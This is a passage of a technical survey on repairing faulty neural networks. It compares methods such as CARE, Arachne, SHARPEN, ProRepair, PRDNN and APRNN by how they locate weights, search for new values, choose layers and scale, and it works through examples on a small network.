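1. ProF bounds the outputs of the last hidden layer over all similar people. It then changes the weights of every layer except the last by gradient descent to narrow these bounds, while also training on a small set of ordinary examples to preserve accuracy.
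2. A solver finds the smallest change to the last layer that guarantees the same class for all the people similar to each person in the repair set.

The repair therefore covers the whole network, and the bounds help decide how to change the weights rather than which ones to change. ProF could in principle rank neurons, since it calculates the width of the range in which each neuron in the last hidden layer can vary among similar people. Multiplying that width by the size of the neuron's output weight would show how much the neuron could affect the prediction. ProF instead adds the widths and reduces their total.

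Loose bounds make the second stage change more than it needs to. In the example above, every input in the region should get a positive output. With interval bounds, the solver has to change the two output weights by about 0.129 in total. With linear relaxation the total falls to 0.098, and with the true set of neuron outputs it would be only 0.075. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, repairs based on interval bounds alone likewise made larger changes to the last layer and left the networks less accurate.

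In tests on nine combinations of dataset and sensitive feature, ProF eliminated unfairness for everyone in the repair sets. Across the full datasets, the average share of people with unfair predictions fell from 10.56% to 0.43% with ProF and to 4.54% with CARE. Both methods reduced accuracy by a little over two percentage points. ProF took 18 seconds on average and CARE took 244.

Bounds are especially useful when the definition of "similar" also allows small differences in a continuous feature, because no finite list of pairs can then cover every case. Under such definitions, ProF removed all unfairness from the repair sets, while GRFT left an average of 1.5% of the people in those sets with unfair predictions. ProF's results show that a repair can work well without ranking neurons, but not that ranking is useless, because ProF and CARE also differ in how they change the weights.

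### Ranking inputs instead of neurons

Other repair methods use verifiers to decide which part of the input region needs repair. In *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024) leave the original weights unchanged and add a small patch network for each region. They train each patch to reduce a bound on the worst violation in its region. Once that bound reaches zero, it proves that the patched network is correct throughout the region.

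If training does not get that far, they split the parts of the region with the worst bounds. They cut along the input coordinate with the highest score, which is its width multiplied by the rate at which the violation changes with it. ProRepair uses a similar score. In the small network, m = x1 − 2·x2 on the box and both coordinates have a width of 0.2, so x1 scores 0.2, x2 scores 0.4, and the method would split x2 first. This localizes difficult inputs, not the neurons responsible for errors on them.

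ProRepair also uses linear relaxation to find a target range, but for a whole layer at once. It searches for a small box of hidden-layer outputs that the later layers are guaranteed to handle correctly. It then trains the earlier layers to move the failing input's hidden-layer output into that box.

VeRe is unusual among these methods in using formal bounds to rank neurons. Dong and colleagues (see the second section) also used a verifier, but chose neurons by their gradients on a counterexample. SHARPEN (2026) ranks neurons by approximate Shapley values on sampled inputs. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* argues that formal methods often struggle to scale to larger networks.

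### When bounds are too loose

Exact verification of a network is NP-hard, and Ma and colleagues say in the ProRepair paper that solvers can handle only networks with hundreds of neurons. Methods based on relaxation can handle about 100,000 neurons. The 72-billion-parameter language model from the first section is far beyond both limits.

Loose bounds can also put the wrong neuron first in a ranking. Suppose a neuron a, whose output lies between 0 and 1, feeds two identical later neurons that both compute ReLU(a − 0.5). The network adds five times one of them to its output and subtracts five times the other, so the two paths cancel and a has no effect. But if linear relaxation uses zero as the lower line for each ReLU, it gives correct but loose bounds of −2.5 and 2.5 on their combined effect. A score based on these bounds would rank a above a neuron that can really change the output by 1.

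Errors like this can accumulate over many layers, since each layer's bounds depend on those of earlier layers. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) offers a partial remedy. It starts from a point where the relaxed network violates the requirement although the real one may not. It scores neurons by how much their relaxation errors contribute to that violation, which separates them from neurons whose bounds are loose but harmless. The verifier uses this score to choose which neurons to split into separate cases. A similar check might help a repair method avoid neurons that rank high only because their bounds are loose, but the score identifies neurons that hinder a proof rather than neurons that cause the network to fail.

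Splitting the input region also tightens bounds but takes more computation. To repair the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have only five inputs, ProRepair split the region into between 22 and 445 parts, depending on the network. The number of parts needed can grow quickly with the number of inputs. ProRepair also used an exact verifier for cases that relaxation could not settle.

Even an exact bound on a neuron's influence does not guarantee that a repair exists. In the small network, h2 has enough influence to correct the whole box. But as the first section showed, any new weights that put F in class A also put (2, 2) there. If (2, 2) belongs in class B, no change to the weights can classify both points correctly, whichever neuron ranks first. When a suitable repair exists, the search for new weights may still fail to find it.

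## How do search methods change the located weights, and how does their number matter?

Localization identifies the weights to change but doesn't give their new values. Many repair methods find these values by search. They run the network with many candidate values, score the results and use the scores to choose the next candidates.

### Why repair often does without gradients

Suppose a method changes only one weight in the small network, the one from x2 to h2, and counts how many of the inputs F, P and Q the network gets right. The count is 2 when the weight is above 1, because the network gets F wrong, and 3 when the weight is between 0 and 1. Below 0 the count is 2 again, because the network gets Q wrong. The weight is currently 2, and small changes to it don't change the count, so the gradient there is zero and doesn't show which way to change the weight. Repair rate, break rate and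 accuracy are all counts of this kind.

Training avoids the problem by lowering a smooth loss instead, but that loss can also fall when the network only becomes more confident about inputs it already classifies correctly. *Arachne* tried gradient descent on the weights it had located, with all others frozen, and this almost never changed the number of targeted errors. The paper suggests that the loss surface was too rough. But gradient descent does not always fail. I-REPAIR, which uses it, cut the success rate of backdoor attacks by 88% to 100% in SHARPEN's tests, although accuracy fell by as much as 52%.

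In some systems, the correct network output is unknown. *Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) repairs networks that control a car's acceleration or an engine's fuel supply. No single acceleration command is clearly right or wrong, but a simulation shows whether the car kept a safe distance throughout a drive. The paper's method, ContrRep, treats the simulated car as a black box, so it cannot send gradients back through the simulation. Instead, it searches for weights that make as many simulated drives as possible pass.

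### What the search tries to improve

A fitness function gives each candidate a single number. Arachne's rewards correct answers on both passing and failing inputs, and higher is better.

```
score(input) = 1                 if the network classifies it correctly
             = 1 / (loss + 1)    otherwise

fitness = Σ score(passing inputs) + α · Σ score(failing inputs)
```

The second line of the score rewards partial progress. With cross-entropy loss, F scores 0.43 at its current margin of −1 and would score 0.52 at −0.4. The score approaches 0.59 as the margin nears zero. It jumps to 1 when the answer becomes correct and stays there, so the search gains nothing from making a correct answer more confident.

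The default α is 10. Correcting F then adds 5.7 to the fitness, while breaking a passing input by the same margin subtracts 0.57, so one correction outweighs nine such breaks. *Arachne* reports the effect of α on the most common error in a classifier of small colour photographs. With α at 10, accuracy rose by 40 percentage points on the misclassified class and fell by 37 points on the class the network had confused with it. With α at 1, the changes were about 6 and 4 points.

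CARE's fitness function measures failure, so lower is better.

```
fitness = (1 − α) · undesirable behaviour + α · (1 − accuracy)
```

Undesirable behaviour is measured as the success rate of a backdoor, the share of inputs that violate a safety property, or the share of sampled pairs that get different predictions because of a sensitive feature. A larger α protects accuracy here, the opposite of its effect in Arachne. Sun and colleagues chose α separately for each network. In a network that predicts whether a bank's customers will open a term deposit, the gap between age groups was 5.4 percentage points before repair, 0.1 points after repair with an α of 0.1, and 3.7 points with an α of 0.9.

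### Particle swarm optimization

The three algorithms below differ in how they choose new candidates, and an example with two weights is enough to show this. When Arachne scored the small network's first-layer weights on F and P, it located the weight from x2 to h1, here called a, and the weight from x2 to h2, called b. Their current values are a = 0 and b = 2. As long as neither is negative, the margin is 1 + 2a − b at F and 2a − b at Q, and the margin at P does not depend on them. A repair must make the margin positive at F and negative at Q, so b must lie between 2a and 2a + 1.

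CARE uses particle swarm optimization. Each particle is a complete set of values for the located weights and moves through the space of possible values with a velocity.

```
velocity ← ω · velocity + R(0, c1) · (own best − position)
                        + R(0, c2) · (swarm's best − position)
position ← position + velocity
```

R(0, c) is a random number between 0 and c. The first term keeps the particle moving in its current direction, and the other two pull it towards the best position it has found and the best position any particle has found. Sun and colleagues set ω to 0.8 and both c1 and c2 to 0.41, and used 20 particles and at most 100 iterations.

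Suppose a particle starts at rest at (0, 2), the swarm's best position is (0.2, 1.5), and every random number is 0.4. The margin at F is −1 at the start and −0.1 at the swarm's best position, so both fail. The particle's first three moves bring its margin to −0.64, −0.14 and 0.28. After two moves it is close to the swarm's best position, and on the third its momentum carries it past that position to values that work.

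Sun and colleagues say that every particle starts at the original weights with zero velocity. Under the equations alone, all three terms would then be zero and no particle would ever move, so the program presumably adds some initial variation.

### Differential evolution

Arachne uses differential evolution, which builds a new candidate from the differences between existing ones. For each candidate X in the population, it picks three others at random and computes

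```
V = X1 + F · (X2 − X3)
```

The mutation rate F (unrelated to the input F) is a random number between 0.5 and 1, redrawn each generation. Suppose F is 0.5, X is the original pair (0, 2), and the other three pairs are (0.1, 1.6), (0.4, 2.0) and (0, 2.4).

```
V = (0.1, 1.6) + 0.5 · (0.4, −0.4) = (0.3, 1.4)
```

All four existing candidates misclassify the input F, but V gives it a margin of 0.2 and keeps P and Q correct.

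Crossover then combines X and V into a new candidate. One element, chosen at random, always takes its value from V. Each of the others takes its value from V with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise keeps its value from X. In this example, the candidate therefore equals V 70% of the time. The other possible candidates, (0.3, 2) and (0, 1.4), both leave the margin at −0.4, so the repair in this step depends on changing both weights together. The candidate replaces X if its fitness is at least as high. Fitness rises from 6.3 to 12 with both changes and to 7.2 with only one, so the candidate replaces X in every case.

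*Arachne* draws each weight's starting values from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of all the weights in its layer. The stated aim is to search near the original weights, but a weight that is unusually large for its layer may start far from its trained value.

### CMA-ES

SHARPEN uses the Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy, or CMA-ES. It samples changes to the weights from a normal distribution and then alters the distribution itself. The distribution has a centre, which starts at zero change, a step size σ and a covariance matrix C, which records the weights that tend to change together in good candidates. In simplified form, with y_k drawn from a normal distribution with covariance C, one round is

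```
candidate k = centre + σ · y_k
centre ← centre + σ · Σ w_k · y_k
C      ← (1 − r) · C + r · Σ w_k · y_k · y_kᵀ
```

The sums run over the best candidates, the weights w_k are larger for better ones, and r is a learning rate. The full algorithm also uses the centre's recent path, raising σ when the centre keeps moving in the same direction and lowering it when successive moves cancel each other out.

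In the small network, the (a, b) pairs (0.3, 1.4), (0.6, 1.9) and (0.9, 2.4) all work, with b increasing as a increases. As CMA-ES finds such candidates, it samples more often along that diagonal. SHARPEN's paper, *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, uses CMA-ES for this reason, arguing that particle swarms often struggle when the best value of one weight depends on another.

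SHARPEN's fitness function combines the remaining violation with penalties for lost accuracy, large weight changes, and activations on failing inputs that differ from the original network's activations on harmless inputs.

The choice of search algorithm also affects the outcome. The paper replaced CMA-ES with RACOS, which samples candidates from shrinking boxes, and repaired the same neurons in five fairness tests. On average, RACOS reduced unfairness by 87.4% with a 3.0% accuracy loss, and CMA-ES reduced it by 78.1% with a 1.8% loss. The paper favors CMA-ES for its balance between fairness and accuracy. But RACOS does better, at 84.4 against 76.2, on the score the paper uses elsewhere, which subtracts the accuracy loss from the reduction in unfairness.

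### Searching for the repair site as well

All three algorithms take the repair site as given. A genetic search can choose the site too if each candidate lists both the weights to change and their new values. A mutation can then add a weight to the list, remove one, or alter a value. In the small network, a candidate might lower the weight from x1 to h2 from 1 to 0.5, which raises the margin at F only to −0.5. A mutation can correct F by restoring that weight to 1 and instead lowering the weight from x2 to h2 to 0.9.

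This freedom makes the search much larger. Sun and colleagues rejected genetic algorithms for a similar reason, arguing that mutating many elements greatly enlarges the search space.

A compromise is to keep a localization step but let the selected weights change during the search. *Adaptive Search-based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Li Calsi, Duran and colleagues, 2023) combines fault localization with adaptive search. Repeating localization during a search keeps the ranking up to date, but each repetition takes time, and candidates already in the population may lack values for newly selected weights.

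Search can also choose the repair method. Zhang and Chan (2021) describe Plum, which applies several repair strategies to a network, tests the resulting candidates, and uses the strategy with the best overall effect. Plum improved test accuracy over the baselines by 2.49% and 3.11% on two collections of photographs.

### Counting the variables

Each ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network is small, with 5 inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, and 5 outputs.

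| Part of the network | Weights | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to first hidden layer | 5 × 50 = 250 | 50 | 300 |
| Five connections between hidden layers | 5 × 50 × 50 = 12,500 | 250 | 12,750 |
| Last hidden layer to outputs | 50 × 5 = 250 | 5 | 255 |
| Whole network | 13,000 | 305 | 13,305 |

CARE selects 30 neurons here, or 10% of the total. Each neuron in the second to sixth hidden layers has 50 incoming weights and a bias, while each neuron in the first has only six parameters, so the 30 neurons have at most 1,530 parameters. Localization therefore removes at least 88% of the variables but can still leave over a thousand. With 1,530 variables, CMA-ES would have to estimate about 1.2 million distinct entries in its covariance matrix, compared with about 88.5 million for the whole network.

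Arachne searches far fewer variables because it locates individual weights. In three small image classifiers, it located 7.6, 11.6 and 14.3 weights on average. *Arachne* sets the search population to 100, following earlier advice that this is enough for problems with fewer than 30 variables, and the number of located weights was mostly below that limit. The paper also warns that searching over every weight of a located neuron could make the search space grow enormously. In the network that classifies pictures of clothing, each hidden neuron has 784 incoming weights, so a single neuron would give the search about 26 times as many variables as the limit.

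### How results vary with the number selected

The SHARPEN paper varied the number of neurons selected in one image classifier with a backdoor. The score peaked at 20 neurons and then declined. According to the paper, selecting too few neurons leaves out some that the repair needs, while selecting too many adds unnecessary changes and makes the search harder. The test covered only one network and one kind of attack, so 20 is not a general recommendation.

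Research on ordinary software has found a similar peak. In *Evolving Software*, Renzullo, Weimer and Forrest (2023) combined neutral mutations, which are changes that leave a program's tested behaviour intact. As they combined more mutations, the probability of a repair rose to a single peak, often at a large number of mutations, and then fell. The parallel is loose because a change to a located neuron is not guaranteed to preserve correct behaviour.

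Lyu and colleagues more directly tested the effect of selecting too many weights. They planted faults in 10 weights of each controller, then gave ContrRep either those 10 alone or those 10 plus two or four weights without planted faults. The table shows the average percentage of tests passed.

| Controller | Before repair | 10 weights | 12 weights | 14 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 450 weights | 20 | 80.6 | 83.8 | 91.5 |
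| Cruise control, 1,800 weights | 24 | 80.5 | 81.4 | 73.2 |
| Fuel control, 450 weights | 52 | 71.6 | 78.0 | 82.6 |
| Fuel control, 675 weights | 35 | 72.9 | 43.8 | 59.6 |

The four extra weights helped in both of the smallest controllers and hurt in the other two. (The last figure may be too high, since the paper's counts of repaired and broken tests imply about 46%.) But ContrRep used five candidates per weight, so changing more weights also meant a larger search. With 50 generations and 100 tests, 10 weights required 250,000 simulated tests and 14 required 350,000. Lyu and colleagues think this extra exploration explains the improvements. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether including weights that didn't cause the failures helps when the number of evaluations is fixed.

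The permitted values may matter too. ContrRep lets each weight vary only between half and twice its current value, so it cannot change a weight's sign or change a weight that is zero. The planted faults were random values, so some of the original values may have been outside these limits. In that case, changing an extra weight could provide another way to correct the behaviour. In the small network, raising the weight from x2 to h1 can repair F, but this rule would prevent it because that weight is zero.

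### Why running time can stay flat while the search gets harder

SHARPEN's running time barely changed with the number of neurons selected. It spends most of that time running the whole network on test inputs to score each candidate, which takes about the same time whether the candidate changes 20 weights or 2,000. Arachne also scores every candidate on all the available passing inputs. With 100 candidates in each of 100 generations and about 5,000 pictures, a full search would run the network about 50 million times.

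But SHARPEN also stops after a fixed number of evaluations, so a larger search space leads to a worse result rather than a longer running time. This is consistent with the decline after 20 neurons.

Searching more weights can require more evaluations because a random step tends to make less progress in a larger space. Suppose only one direction in the space of weights improves the margin at a failing input, and the search takes a step of fixed length in a random direction. With two weights, the step moves on average 64% of its length along the useful direction, forwards or backwards. This falls to about 15% with 30 weights, 2% with 1,530, and 0.7% with 13,305. The rest of the step does not help with this input and may cause failures on others. If the added weights also influence the failure, however, each step can achieve more, so a site can be too small as well as too large.

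Population-based methods usually use more candidates when there are more weights to change. At ContrRep's rate of five per weight, 50 generations would need 382,500 candidates for the 1,530 parameters above and about 3.3 million for the whole ACAS Xu network. When Sun and colleagues let their particle swarm change every weight, it did not converge in the time CARE had taken.

Another option is to run fewer tests on each candidate repair. ContrRep has a faster version that sorts the failing tests by how close they came to passing. If a candidate still fails one of them, the method skips all the harder ones and counts them as failed. For the passing tests, it starts with those that are easiest to break, and once one of them still passes, it skips the rest and counts them as passed. This reduced the number of simulated tests by 43% to 84%, but usually gave worse repairs. With 10 weights in the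 larger fuel controller, the share of tests passed fell from 72.9% to 50.7%.

### What localization costs

A smaller repair search saves time overall only if locating the site is quick enough. The SHARPEN paper timed both locating and repairing for backdoor repair on three image classifiers. Each cell gives the seconds spent locating, then repairing.

| Method | VGG13 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
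| CARE | 43 + 466 | 46 + 543 | 34,324 + 5,543 |
| I-REPAIR | 4 + 8 | 20 + 19 | 1,196 + 305 |
| INNER | 226 + 146 | 315 + 154 | 389 + 229 |
| SHARPEN | 8 + 24 | 4 + 24 | 12 + 169 |

On VGG16, CARE took nine and a half hours to locate neurons, 86% of its total time, and reduced the success rate of the attacks by less than 2%. On the two smaller classifiers, it located neurons in under a minute and reduced that rate by 83% to 100%. CARE's running time rises with both the number of neurons and the time each run takes. The images for VGG16 also had 49 times as many pixels as those for VGG13. SHARPEN needs only one backward pass per layer.

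In Sun and colleagues' own tests, CARE spent between 7% and 18% of its time on localization for the ACAS Xu networks, but between 38% and 80% for the fairness repairs, where the networks were even smaller. In one fairness repair, locating the neurons took 103 seconds and changing their weights took 26.

Arachne's repairs took 2 to 23 minutes, including localization. Apricot, which relies on retraining, took 1.5 to 9.5 hours on the same networks. SHARPEN was faster than both CARE and INNER in every test, but its backdoor repairs compare the faulty network with a clean earlier version. The 12 seconds it spent locating neurons in VGG16 do not include the 100 epochs of training that produced that version.

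## Which layer should be repaired?

Search methods can change weights anywhere in a network, but methods that guarantee a repair usually have to pick a layer first. Most of them pass the requirement to a solver as linear constraints on the new weights, and the constraints are generally linear only if the repair changes a single layer.

### Why two layers are harder than one

Suppose a repair of the small network may change both the weight from x2 to h2, here called w, and the output weight on h2, called v. Their current values are 2 and 1. At the failing input F = (1, 1), the margin is

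```
m = 2 − v · (1 + w)
```

The unknowns v and w are multiplied together, so the constraints on them are not linear. One repair keeps v at 1 and lowers w to 0.8, and another lowers v to 0.2 and raises w to 8. Both give a margin of 0.2 at F and keep P = (2, 0) and Q = (0, 1) correct. But their average, v = 0.6 and w = 4.4, gives a margin of −1.24 at F, so it fails there. If the constraints were linear, any weighted average of two solutions would also be a solution, and solvers for linear problems depend on this.

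Changing only an early layer avoids these products, but it can switch ReLUs on or off. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(h2 − 4). At F, h2 equals 1 + w, so this neuron switches on when w rises above 3, and the margin then changes at a different rate. Each ReLU that the repair can affect may add a bend like this to each input's margin. Even two hidden neurons and three inputs allow 64 combinations of on and off.

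*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof by Goldberger and colleagues (2020) that repairing a ReLU network is NP-hard even if only one layer may change. Goldberger and colleagues encoded the network exactly and gave it to a verifier. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, this approach repaired only three inputs of an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network in a few days.

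### One layer as a linear program

The output layer is the easy case, because no ReLU follows it. The hidden neurons output (1, 3) at F, (2, 2) at P and (0, 2) at Q, whatever happens to the output weights v1 and v2. If every margin must be at least 0.1 on the correct side of zero, the repair problem is

```
minimize    |v1 − 2| + |v2 − 1|
subject to  1·v1 − 3·v2 ≥  0.1     (F in class A)
            2·v1 − 2·v2 ≥  0.1     (P in class A)
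            0·v1 − 2·v2 ≤ −0.1     (Q in class B)
```

This is a linear program, which a solver can handle in polynomial time. The solution lowers v2 from 1 to about 0.63 and leaves v1 unchanged. Minimizing the largest single change instead gives v1 = 2.275 and v2 = 0.725. The objective therefore affects how many weights change, even within a chosen layer.

Repairing an earlier layer is also a linear program if each neuron must stay on or off as it was for each input. This requires extra constraints, which rule out some good repairs. In the first section, lowering the weight from x1 to h2 to −0.1 repaired F, but it also switches h2 off at P, so a solver with these constraints cannot find that repair.

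A linear program solver can prove that no solution exists, which neither gradient descent nor random search can do. Suppose the input (−1, 1) belongs in class A and Q in class B. Their hidden outputs are (0, 1) and (0, 2), so v2 must be negative for the first input and positive for the second. No change to the output layer can classify both inputs correctly.

For the first layer, an infeasible program shows only that no repair exists under the original patterns. With those patterns, h1 is off at (−1, 1) and h2 cannot be negative, so the margin cannot be positive and the program has no solution. But changing the weight from x1 to h1 from 1 to −0.6 switches h1 on at (−1, 1) and gives a margin of 0.2, while Q stays at −2. A repair therefore does exist in this layer, although it would break P.

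### PRDNN separates activations from values

PRDNN, Sotoudeh and Thakur's 2021 method, keeps the activation patterns fixed by using two copies of the network. The activation channel has the original weights and determines which neurons are on. The value channel computes the output with the repaired weights. If a neuron is on in the activation channel, the matching neuron in the value channel outputs its input unchanged, even if it is negative. Otherwise, it outputs zero. Repair changes only the value channel, so the output is a linear function of the weights in any single layer of that channel.

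This can repair failures that no weights in the original architecture could. Suppose (−1, 1) and F belong in class A, and Q, the midpoint between them, belongs in class B. If one output weight is positive and the other negative, as they are here, the neuron with the positive weight has to be on at both (−1, 1) and F to make their margins positive. Its output at Q is then the average of its outputs at (−1, 1) and F, and the other neuron subtracts at most the average of what it subtracts at those points. The margin at Q is therefore at least the average of two positive margins, which puts Q in class A. Output weights with the same sign also fail, because they cannot produce both positive and negative margins.

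Raising two weights in the value channel, x1 to h1 and x1 to h2, from 1 to 2.1 gives the correct answer at all four points. At (−1, 1), h2 is on in the activation channel, so the network keeps its value of −0.1, which an ordinary ReLU would turn into zero. The margin is 0.1 at (−1, 1), 0.1 at F, 4.2 at P and −2 at Q.

The drawback is that the repaired network's output can jump, unlike the original's. At the edge of the region where h2 is on, near the point (−2, 1), the repaired margin is about 2.2 on one side and 0 on the other. The repaired network also has to store and run both channels.

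PRDNN cuts a continuous region along the lines where ReLUs switch. The output is linear within each piece, so it's enough to constrain the corners, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call key points. A corner shared by two pieces counts once for each piece. The square around F from the first section lies within a single piece, so its four corners are enough.

### APRNN adds the later biases

APRNN, the method of Tao and colleagues, keeps the original architecture. It changes the weights of one layer together with the biases of that layer and all later ones. The repair problem stays linear because a bias is added to a neuron's input and only unchanged weights multiply it afterwards.

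Adding a single bias of 1.1 to the small network's margin gives 0.1 at F, 3.1 at P and −0.9 at Q, which repairs F without changing the weights. It also leaves (2, 2) in class B, with a margin of −0.9. Without biases, F and (2, 2) must be in the same class.

APRNN also needs the network to be linear over each region it repairs, so it first changes the network if it isn't. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with a one-input network in which a hidden neuron computes ReLU(x − 2). The output must stay between 0 and 0.4 as x runs from 1.5 to 3. Correcting the output only at the two endpoints left it at about 0.53 at x = 2, where the neuron switches on. APRNN therefore used one linear program to change the neuron's input to 0.75x − 2.25, which keeps the neuron off until x reaches 3. A second linear program then changed the output layer, and the final output rises in a straight line from 0.1 to 0.4.

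APRNN can thus change weights in several layers, one program at a time. But removing a bend also removes something the network learned in training. A failed attempt also doesn't prove that no repair exists, since a network can meet the requirement without being linear over the region.

### Several layers, blocks and simpler rules

"Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks" (Refaeli and Katz) splits the network into parts and repairs one layer in each. In the small network, this could mean choosing target outputs of 1.2 for h1 and 2.7 for h2 at F. The first layer has to produce those numbers, and the output layer has to classify them as A. Because the targets are known, no unknown weights are multiplied together, but the method also has to search for good targets.

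Tao and Thakur's parametric linear relaxation (2024) builds on the bounds described in the fifth section. Those bounds normally apply to a network with known weights. The method writes them as expressions in the new weights, so a solver can choose weights whose bounds satisfy the requirement. This avoids listing every corner of the region, but a loose bound can exclude a repair that would have worked.

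Large image networks consist of repeated blocks of layers. *ArchRepair* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the block as the unit of repair and can change its architecture as well as its weights. A block gives the repair more freedom than a single layer, but architecture search adds choices that a linear program over fixed layers doesn't have.

Other methods use simpler rules. NNrepair repairs either an inner layer or the last one, and SHARPEN ranks the layers before it ranks neurons. In image networks, CARE considers only the dense layers. This keeps the number of neurons manageable, but it works only if a repair near the output is good enough.

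### What happened when researchers tried each layer

Sotoudeh and Thakur used PRDNN to repair ten layers of SqueezeNet separately. The failing inputs were the natural photographs mentioned in the first section, and they measured the side effect as the accuracy lost on about 500 ordinary photographs.

| Photographs to repair | Layers with a repair | Accuracy lost, best layer (points) | Accuracy lost, worst layer (points) | Time for best layer |
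|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 of 10 | 3.6 | 39.0 | 1 min 39 s |
| 200 | 10 of 10 | 1.1 | 40.8 | 2 min 51 s |
| 400 | 10 of 10 | 5.1 | 51.4 | 4 min 45 s |
| 752 | 7 of 10 | 5.3 | 58.8 | 8 min 28 s |

With 752 photographs, the solver ran out of time on one layer and proved that two others had no repair. Every successful repair corrected all the listed photographs, so that result could not be used to choose the best layer. Speed was no help either, because the fastest layer to repair was also the most damaging one in the runs with 100 and 752 photographs.

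Repairing later layers consistently reduced accuracy less, and Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest trying those layers first in networks of this kind. The best-layer figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the same 500 photographs were used both to choose the layer and to measure the loss of accuracy. With 752 photographs, trying every layer took 4 hours 10 minutes in sequence, or 1 hour 26 minutes in parallel.

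Sotoudeh and Thakur got a different result with a small digit classifier, which they required to classify each chosen digit correctly at every level of fog between a clear and a foggy image. They repaired either the second or the third of its three layers.

| Digits to repair | Layer | Accuracy lost on clear digits (points) | Accuracy gained on other foggy digits (points) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
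| 10 | second | 1.3 | 30.7 | 115 s |
| 10 | third | 5.7 | 32.1 | 1.7 s |
| 100 | second | 2.4 | 42.9 | 656 s |
| 100 | third | 5.9 | 46.0 | 18.4 s |

Here, repairing the earlier layer did less damage to performance on clear digits, while repairing the last layer was much faster and generalized slightly better to new foggy digits. The best choice depends on whether clear digits, foggy digits or computing time matters most.

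In an ACAS Xu network, only the last layer could be repaired. The repair took 21 seconds and made the network satisfy the safety property on ten two-dimensional slices of the input space. It broke none of 5,466 correct test points and corrected about 95% of 5,466 other failures.

The infeasible results for the other layers are weaker evidence than they appear. The safety property permits either of two instructions to the aircraft, but a linear program cannot express "or". Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore required whichever instruction had scored higher in the original network at each key point. This ruled out repairs that would have satisfied the safety property by switching to the other instruction. BIRDNN, which has no such restriction and gives no guarantee, could correct nearly all the failing test inputs of an ACAS Xu network from any layer.

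### When the last layer is enough

Nawas, Tao and Thakur, in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (2024), found that repairing the last layer works well for vision Transformers. Each class has its own group of output weights in that layer, and their method, PRoViT, changes only the groups for classes that appear among the failing images. It also requires the correct class's new score to exceed the highest original score, so that no unchanged class can score higher.

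They tested PRoViT on photographs altered to show fog, frost, snow or unusual brightness. In a Transformer called ViT-L/32, it corrected the classification of 2,000 altered images from four classes. Accuracy fell by 0.01 percentage points on ordinary photographs and rose by 43.8 points on other altered images from those classes. When the repair covered 10,000 images from 20 classes, the fall was 0.02 points and the rise was 31.7. This larger repair took 52 minutes.

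Nawas and colleagues conclude that this rule does not suit older convolutional networks, but their results depend heavily on how the last layer changes. The table shows repairs of 2,000 images from four classes.

| Network | Accuracy lost with linear program (points) | Accuracy lost with fine-tuning of last layer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/32 (Transformer) | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| VGG19 (convolutional) | 1.03 | 56.01 |
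| ResNet152 (convolutional) | 11.28 | 77.92 |

Fine-tuning the last layer left ResNet152 with an accuracy of about 0.4%, the score of a network that recognizes the four repaired classes perfectly and never predicts any of the other 996. The linear program did far less damage, and lowered VGG19's accuracy by only about one point. The last layer is a poor choice for ResNet152 in this test, but the evidence against it in VGG19 comes mainly from fine-tuning. Nawas and colleagues leave open why Transformers do so well.

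### What makes the program large

The size of a linear program used for repair depends on the repair site, which determines the number of unknowns, and on the inputs, which determine the number of constraints. A continuous region of inputs can add a very large number of constraints.

The foggy digits show separately how the choice of layer and the number of inputs affect repair time. With 100 digits, both layers had the same 16,024 key points, but the solver took 624 seconds for the second layer and 13 seconds for the third. In the third layer, going from 10 to 100 digits raised the number of key points about ninefold and the total time about elevenfold.

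PRoViT reduces the number of unknowns and constraints. The Transformer ViT-B/16 has 768 inputs to its last layer and 1,000 classes, so changing the whole layer means 769,000 unknowns. With 700 images, a standard linear program has about 700,000 constraints. The 700 images came from only 14 classes, so PRoViT's program had 10,766 unknowns and about 10,500 constraints. PRoViT took 261 seconds, compared with 28,115 for the standard program, and the repaired networks had similar accuracy. The standard program ran out of memory beyond 700 images. This saving disappears if the failing images include every class.

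Repairing a smaller layer does not stop the number of constraints from growing with the number of corners in a region. The last layer of an ACAS Xu network has only 255 weights and biases, but Sotoudeh and Thakur's ten slices produced more than 150,000 key points. Each point needs four constraints to make one of the five instructions beat the other four, so the repair needs over 600,000 constraints in total.

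In higher dimensions, the main problem is the number of corners. A box has 2 corners in one dimension, 4 in two and 65,536 in sixteen, and APRNN needs constraints for every one. Each added dimension doubles the number of corners, even if the number of weights in the repair site stays the same. In their 2025 paper on ProRepair, Ma and colleagues report that APRNN's program for a single 16-dimensional region had over a billion coefficients and took over 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory to solve.

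### ProRepair changes the early layers

ProRepair avoids the corners by giving up the linear program. It keeps the last part of the network unchanged and trains everything before it. The early part turns an input into features, which are the numbers that the last part classifies. For a single failing input, the repair has three steps:

1. Draw a small box around the input's current features and use linear relaxation to bound the last part's output over the whole box.
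2. If the bound does not prove that every point in the box gives a correct output, move the centre of the box to the point that looks best according to the bound, and repeat.
3. Train the early layers to move the input's features towards the centre of the final box. Any features inside the box are guaranteed to give a correct answer.

In the small network, the features of F are h1 = 1 and h2 = 3. A box around them that extends 0.1 in each direction has a lowest margin of 2·0.9 − 3.1 = −1.3. Each move raises h1 by 0.1 and lowers h2 by 0.1, which raises the lowest margin by 0.3. After five moves the centre is (1.5, 2.5) and the lowest margin is 0.2, so the box is safe.

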